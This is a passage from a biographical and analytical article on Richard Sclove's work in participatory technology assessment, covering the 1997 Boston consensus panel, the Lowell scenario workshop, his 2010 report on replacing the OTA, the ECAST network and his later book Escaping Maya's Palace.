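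After two weekends of preparation, the panel met in public at Tufts from 2 to 4 April. Sixteen experts testified, seven of them from companies. The organisers could not afford to keep most of them for a second day, so they dropped the joint cross-examination used in Denmark, in which the panel could set the experts against one another.

In a four-page statement, the panel called for protecting privacy on the internet and involving communities in telecommunications policy. It also wanted high-tech companies to return a share of their earnings to communities and non-profit organisations. A *Boston Globe* reporter thought the recommendations leaned noticeably to the left.

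Critics had some grounds for suspicion about how the panel was organised. Six of the twelve steering committee members, including Sclove, also testified as experts, and potential panellists had received an article of his on the promise of consensus conferences. This doesn't show that he steered the conclusions, but a company that disliked them would surely have raised the point.

The choice of witnesses was a more serious problem on at least one subject. Sclove later regretted that the panel had heard three enthusiasts for computers in schools and no critic. A member of the steering committee told Guston's interviewers he had learned from the experts that no evidence showed computers improved learning, and he was dismayed when the panel "joined the rush to hardwire every school". The panellists may have valued computer skills for other reasons, but all 15 started with little knowledge of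 the subject and so depended heavily on whoever chose the witnesses.

### What the panel changed

In the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Ordinary Folks Recommend Good Policy*, Sclove presents the event as proof that democratic decisions about technology are possible and practical in the United States. He says the panellists ended up knowing more about telecommunications than the average member of Congress who votes on it. Nobody tested either group, so his comparison was a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one.

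Guston's independent evaluation happened only because he volunteered his graduate class when the organisers had no money for one. Seven to nine months after the panel, his students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the 15 panellists and nearly all the experts. He looked for changes in laws, budgets, regulations or any other public decision. None of the interviewees could name any, and they agreed on this more than on anything else.

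The organisers had meant the panel mainly as a trial of the method, and the panellists had chosen not to take up issues then before the government. Congress had already passed a major telecommunications law in 1996, and the remaining decisions were much more detailed than anything in the panel's statement. Edward Markey, the local congressman and a senior Democrat on telecommunications, said publicly that he hoped others would repeat the process around the country. Two of his staff told the interviewers that the report was not timely.

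The effects on the people involved were easier to find. Nine of the 14 panellists said they had learned something about telecommunications, and all 14 said they would very likely serve again. Eleven of the 20 experts and organisers said they had learned something about citizen participation, mostly that it can work. But only four panellists felt more able to influence public decisions, and five were dissatisfied with the panel's report, which one of them said the panel had rushed at the end.

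Guston judged that the pilot, as a demonstration, deserved to "be hailed as a success". His evidence supported Sclove's more basic claim that a mixed group of Americans could do the work. The organisers had much less support for their second goal, building panels into policymaking. A Danish panel reported to a parliament that had an agency for the purpose, while Congress had closed its own technology assessment office 18 months before the Boston panel met. Guston warned that continuing to hold panels without seeking ways to influence policy would be "a cruel hoax on the participants". Sclove came to a similar view, and in 2010 he suggested that government bodies commissioning a panel should wait for its report before making their decision, then respond formally.

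In March 1998, students at McMaster University in Canada organised a small consensus conference, for $1,825, on whether every student should have to use a laptop. Their panel was critical of the idea. By 2010, Sclove had counted 14 American adaptations of the consensus conference. University groups organised nearly all of them as research projects, and most had no tie to a government body. Scheufele (2011), in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, noted the renewed interest in consensus conferences for controversial new technologies and argued that public meetings might not be the answer.

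### The Lowell workshop of 2002

The scenario workshop, the second method Sclove imported, had a closer link to a government that could use the results. In April 2002, Loka and two university centres held one in Lowell, Massachusetts, on making the city more sustainable. According to UMass Lowell's *Scenario Workshop Project*, the Danish board had introduced the method in 1991. Experts write four scenarios about the daily life of an imaginary family 20 years in the future, each with different arrangements for things like water, waste, housing and energy. Participants criticise the scenarios and then develop their own vision and action plan.

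This suited Sclove's theory better than a panel on one subject, because a scenario shows many technologies acting together, as cars, air conditioning and television do in his main example.

Seventy residents took part over two days, among them business and government representatives, technical experts and members of citizens' groups. Many were stakeholders, so the workshop can't show what laypeople would have decided alone. The organisers added a step in which participants judged the scenarios and their own plans against 19 questions about democracy. Each person took one or two questions, and everyone considered the last one. The organisers explained the first question, about time spent alone and with others, by comparing washing clothes at home, at a laundromat and at a village washbasin like the one the women of Ibieca once used.

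Participants also assessed the questions after using them. That was a practical answer to Foltz's objection about who should choose the criteria, although Sclove's side still wrote the first draft.

The mayor hosted a press conference at city hall, where he and the city's planners said they were eager to use the results. That was a warmer reception than the Boston panel got from Washington, but the city had made no binding commitment.

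Sclove eventually gave up the directorship of Loka and became an independent consultant. The institute continued to publish its bulletin, which in March 2001 carried Chopyak's *U.S. Science and Technology Policy* (2001), which called for a new framework for the field. Nilesh Chatterjee later became national coordinator. In 2010 Sclove was still a senior fellow at the institute.

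## The 2010 report, the ECAST network and later work

On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries spent the day discussing climate policy as part of World Wide Views on Global Warming, the first global participatory technology assessment. Sclove was the US adviser to its global secretariat. The Danish Board of Technology coordinated the event to get the results to governments before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen that December.

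According to Sclove, about 90 laypeople met at each of 44 sites, and each group reflected the population of its country or region. They all received the same background material in their own languages and voted on the same questions about the urgency of climate policy, emissions targets and finance. Worldwide, 89 per cent said that rich countries should cut their emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. Among the Americans, who met in five cities, 87 per cent said so, although President Obama had proposed a much smaller cut.

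Using the same questions everywhere let the organisers compare results from Boston and Bangladesh, but it gave participants less freedom than a Danish panel, which wrote its own questions.

Ambassadors from five countries discussed the results in the Danish parliament, and the American partners briefed White House staff. By mid-November the secretariat reported that ministers in eight countries took the results seriously. This is weak evidence of influence, since the secretariat was judging its own project and a minister can take a result seriously without changing position. The Copenhagen summit ended without binding emissions targets. But the project had shown that museums, universities and public agencies could run an assessment together without belonging to a single institution, and Sclove based his next proposal on that.

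### What the OTA did well and badly

Sclove published *Reinventing Technology Assessment* in April 2010 through the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a policy research institute in Washington. Congress had closed the OTA 15 years earlier, and its supporters had been trying to bring it back ever since. In 2001 Rush Holt, a congressman and physicist, found 87 co-sponsors for a bill to restore its funding, but it died in committee without a hearing. He failed again in 2009, when Democrats controlled both houses. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who had voted to keep the agency, joked that scientists exaggerated its importance to Congress.

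Sclove thought the country was worse off without the OTA, though he didn't want the same agency back. The OTA's studies were rigorous and detailed, and its review process kept them non-partisan. A typical study cost $700,000 to $1.4 million, and the agency documented one that helped the government save more than $500 million.

Some of his complaints were practical. The OTA usually took two years to produce a report, which some members of Congress found too slow. It preferred established thinkers to dissidents, and its reports could be bland. Of the 41 studies and reports it published in 1994, only one, on sustainable development in poor countries, gave a reasonably comprehensive account of how several kinds of technology interact.

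Sclove traced much of this to the agency's wish to appear objective. Someone has to decide which of a technology's effects to study, and data can't settle that choice. By presenting familiar values such as efficiency as neutral, the OTA gave them an unearned advantage over the values it left out.

He thought the pretence also made analysts miss things, such as the significance of sofas. Modern sofas usually have separate cushions, which mark out a space for each person. This hardly matters by itself, but people also have their own cutlery, bedrooms, cars and phones, and together these things help to sustain a culture of privacy. An analyst who studied only sofas would never notice this pattern. Seeing it requires starting with a question like why Americans protect their personal space so much more than people in many other cultures have done, and an analyst needs some idea of what matters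 to ask that question.

Assessing every technology together is manageable if the search is for one kind of effect. Disabled campaigners had already shown how well this can work. Because they cared about taking part in social life, they learned to look at buses, kerbs, lifts and public telephones together and ask which of them kept people out.

This is probably the report's most original argument, though people who look for one kind of effect tend to find it. Sclove's remedy was to use several conflicting perspectives and, where necessary, to publish majority and minority reports. That might have been difficult for the OTA, which had to keep the trust of both parties. A report that openly favoured community life over economic growth would have given the OTA's opponents a strong reason to close it sooner. Sclove acknowledged that some of the OTA's caution was a strategy for working in a polarised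 Congress.

### The limits of experts and stakeholders

At other times the OTA relied on a more modest idea of impartiality, that a group of experts who disagree can fairly represent the range of reasonable opinion. Sclove replied that experts can disagree and still share a bias. Suppose two engineers argue about whether a waste dump will leak. Both may want more money for research and less government interference in their field, and both are probably richer than the people who live beside the dump. They also have an interest, usually unconscious, in keeping the argument technical, because people defer to their technical knowledge and they have no special authority on whether it's fair to put the dump in a poor town.

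To test the idea, Sclove compared reports by experts and laypeople on the same subjects. In 1988 the OTA published a 218-page study of research on the human genome. Its chapter on ethics was the shortest, at 11 pages, and nothing of substance from it reached the 15-page summary, which was generally all that members of Congress and their staff read. A Danish lay panel's 1989 report on the same subject began with social and ethical concerns. The panel recalled the "frightening" eugenics programmes of the 1930s. Its members feared that parents might one day abort a fetus for being colour-blind or left-handed, and 14 of the 15 wanted a law against most screening for such conditions.

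Sclove added a pair of American reports from 2006, because Danes might worry more about ethics. A panel in Boston and a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had both reported on biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies. The Boston panel suggested using the data to encourage companies to develop safer chemicals, an idea that academic researchers later called "novel and important". But these two reports differed less than the first pair. The committee included public health specialists and discussed ethics throughout its report, which suggests that choosing different experts would solve part of the problem without involving laypeople. Two pairs can't settle the matter, especially as Sclove chose them himself, and he admitted that his comparison was partly subjective.

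Former OTA staff often said that the agency was already participatory, because companies, unions and campaign groups sat on its advisory panels. Sclove answered that millions of people can share an interest that no organisation defends, as when neighbours are about to lose touch with one another. This is why the Danish board kept stakeholders off its lay panels.

He also gave a Canadian example of what laypeople know. In the 1970s the judge Thomas Berger led a government inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the northern wilderness. Its staff travelled 17,000 miles to 35 remote settlements and recorded the testimony of nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian residents. Hunters added a great deal to the inquiry's understanding of oil spills and how ice scours the seabed. The experts tended to treat the pipeline as a single project, while residents expected it to bring further industrial development.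 Berger's report influenced the government's decision to reject the route.

The inquiry is strong evidence that local people know things experts don't, but weaker evidence for citizens' panels. The hunters understood the ice because they worked on it, and they cared about the pipeline because it would cross land they used. Danish panels were designed so that their members had neither this direct experience nor a personal stake in the issue. A panel in Toronto could have weighed the hunters' testimony, but someone would still have had to travel north to collect it.

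### Harmful, redundant or too costly?

Several members of Congress had wondered whether citizens' panels would usurp their authority. Sclove dismissed this concern because the panels only give advice, and members who talk to lobbyists every day could also listen to ordinary citizens without losing their authority. His answer was a little too quick, since politicians may find it awkward to contradict an unelected panel that seems to speak for the informed public. His description of a panel's verdict as an "inexact, non-authoritative and non-binding" representation of informed opinion addresses this problem better.

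Members of Congress also had a more recent reason to be wary, because some of the public meetings they held on health care in August 2009 had turned into shouting matches. Anyone could attend those meetings, and partisan talk-show hosts and websites had urged people to go. Sclove pointed out that the organisers of a citizens' panel choose who takes part, and that a neutral facilitator stops anyone from dominating.

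Another worry was that panels would duplicate congressional hearings. Sclove replied that the people who speak at hearings are mostly experts and representatives of organised groups. Elected members also have no normal way of finding out what their constituents would think of a technology that doesn't exist yet, because the constituents don't know either. A panel gives some constituents the time and information to form an opinion.

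On cost, he collected estimates for several kinds of public deliberation. Some of them are below.

| Exercise | Participants | Total cost | Cost per participant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical European consensus conference | 16 | $290,000 | $18,000 |
| US National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | 74 | $500,000 | $6,700 |
| European Citizens' Consultations, 2009 | 1,600 | $2.9 million | $1,800 |
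| World Wide Views on Global Warming, 2009 | 4,000 | $3.5 million | $900 |

Sclove estimated that a consensus conference with 24 people from across the United States would cost $400,000 to $800,000, mainly because of travel, hotels and publicity. The Boston panel of 1997 had cost far less, but its members all lived in the area.

A national panel would therefore cost roughly as much as an OTA study, or somewhat less, and take 2 to 12 months instead of two years. But panels are quick largely because they rely on research that experts have already done. In 1993, a Dutch panel on animal biotechnology used an OTA study as its starting point. Where no such study exists, somebody has to pay for one as well as for the panel. Sclove wanted the country to have both kinds of assessment, so his proposal would realistically have cost closer to the sum of the two. That would still be small compared with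 the billions of dollars of investment that a decision might involve.

### A network outside Congress

Restoring the OTA would have been legally easy. Congress had stopped funding the agency in 1995 but never repealed the law that set it up, so it could have funded the agency again and instructed it to include citizens. An official agency would have had public standing and could have timed its reports to suit legislation. But Sclove doubted that Congress would restore it. He also expected the staff of a new OTA to be reluctant to try anything unusual, because they would remember that the old one had lost its funding.

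Meanwhile, Congress had given some assessment work to its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The office had completed four pilot studies since 2002, mostly on technical feasibility and economic costs. In 2008 Congress asked it to make the work permanent, and the office was considering doing one or two studies a year, less than a tenth of the OTA's output.

Sclove preferred an independent network. Universities would develop and evaluate the methods, science museums would provide meeting places that the public already trusted, and policy institutes would take the results to officials. The network's main advantage was that it could start without a vote in Congress. It could also choose its own subjects and work for federal agencies, states or cities as well as Congress.

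The National Citizens' Technology Forum had already tried something similar in March 2008. Its 74 members, in six states, considered technologies that might greatly enhance human abilities. They met locally for a weekend, questioned experts together in nine two-hour online sessions, and then met locally again to write their conclusions. The share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent. All six groups worried about whether regulation would work.

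Sclove admitted that a network would have to work harder than a congressional agency to get officials to use its results. He hoped that a Washington office and varied contacts would make up for this, which seems optimistic given that no public body was waiting for the Boston panel's report. The independence that protects a network from Congress also leaves Congress free to ignore it. In the longer term, Sclove argued, politicians and officials would be able to watch citizens' panels at work, and Congress might eventually want its own. The network could then continue alongside it.

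ECAST began at the event that launched his report, at the Wilson Center in April 2010. According to ECAST's *History*, people from the White House and Congress attended. The network had five founding partners:

- the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes at Arizona State University;
- the Museum of Science in Boston;
- Science Cheerleader, together with its partner site SciStarter, which promote public involvement in science;
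- the Loka Institute;
- the Wilson Center's Science and Technology Innovation Program.

Sclove was a co-founder, and CSPO describes his report as written "in support of launching" the network.

ECAST's first large project was the American part of World Wide Views on Biodiversity, another exercise that the Danish board organised. On 15 September 2012, citizens met in 25 countries, with American meetings in Boston, Washington, Denver and Phoenix. The organisers sent the results to the member countries of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which were meeting the following month. ECAST names no decision that changed as a result. The United States has never ratified the convention, so the American participants were advising a meeting at which their country had no vote. That December, ECAST published a report on the project's lessons for expanding participatory assessment in the United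 States.

### "Escaping Maya's Palace"

Sclove had directed the Loka Institute for thirteen years, according to Metacast's *Richard Sclove, "Escaping Maya's Palace"* (2023), the notes to a podcast interview. He had also briefed the director of the National Science Foundation and the president's science adviser, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science had elected him a fellow. He later worked in a different field, as director of strategic planning at the Mind and Life Institute, which the Dalai Lama co-founded to bring scientists and contemplative thinkers together, and as a project director at the Center for Contemplative Mind in Society.

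His second major book, *Escaping Maya's Palace* (2022), came out of this other interest. It starts from a story in the *Mahabharata*, the ancient Indian epic, in which a young king's character mysteriously changes and he gambles away his kingdom. According to Bookswarm, the company that built the book's website, Sclove finds in the story a clue to a hidden distortion in the psychological and spiritual growth of modern people. He connects this distortion with opioid addiction, social alienation, authoritarian populism and environmental damage. In 2023 the book won a Gold Nautilus Book Award, the top prize in a category for world cultures and personal growth.

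Sclove's *A Silver Lining to the Coming Downturn?*, published in Tikkun in September 2022, gives a short version of the argument. He wrote that in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, especially in north-west Europe, people felt more strongly that they were small, separate selves, and began to crave possessions, entertainment and addictive goods such as sugar, tobacco and coffee. To buy these things they worked harder or forced others to work, and the demand helped to drive the slave trade. The growing economy then disrupted communities and weakened people's ties to one another, which made the craving worse. Sclove argued that capitalism creates the wants it depends on, whereas economists usually assume that production satisfies wants. In his view, psychologists and economists failed to notice this because their disciplines arose after the change had begun to look normal.

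The history is very hard to test, because nobody measured egoism in 1650 and people may have bought more sugar and tobacco because they were pleasant, habit-forming and increasingly cheap. Sclove's hope that a recession might do some good is also uncomfortable, since recessions put people out of work, though he made it conditional on people using the occasion to build stronger local economies and communities.

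The book has more in common with his earlier work than its subject suggests. In a passage about sofas in the 2010 report, he had already asked why Americans were so individualistic. He also described how companies engineer cigarettes and processed foods to keep customers coming back. In Tikkun he still complained that technology draws people away from face-to-face relationships, and still wanted more self-reliant local economies.

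But the new thesis makes it harder for Sclove to put democracy first, as he did in *Democracy and Technology*. If the economy has distorted what people want, a fair vote or a well-run panel may reproduce the distortion. The villagers of Ibieca had good reasons to want running water, but it is less clear how habitual consumers should judge a technology that feeds their habits, or who could tell them they were wrong without taking the decision away from them.

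In an op-ed of 15 October 2025, listed in OtherWords' *Articles by Richard Sclove*, Sclove argued that Americans would need hope as well as resistance to survive a "dark age", and could start by making real connections in their own communities. For a related essay, he made a montage of more than 100 images, with an apocalyptic picture of American politics on the left and self-governing towns and cities on the right (*Building Hope in a Time of Darkness*).
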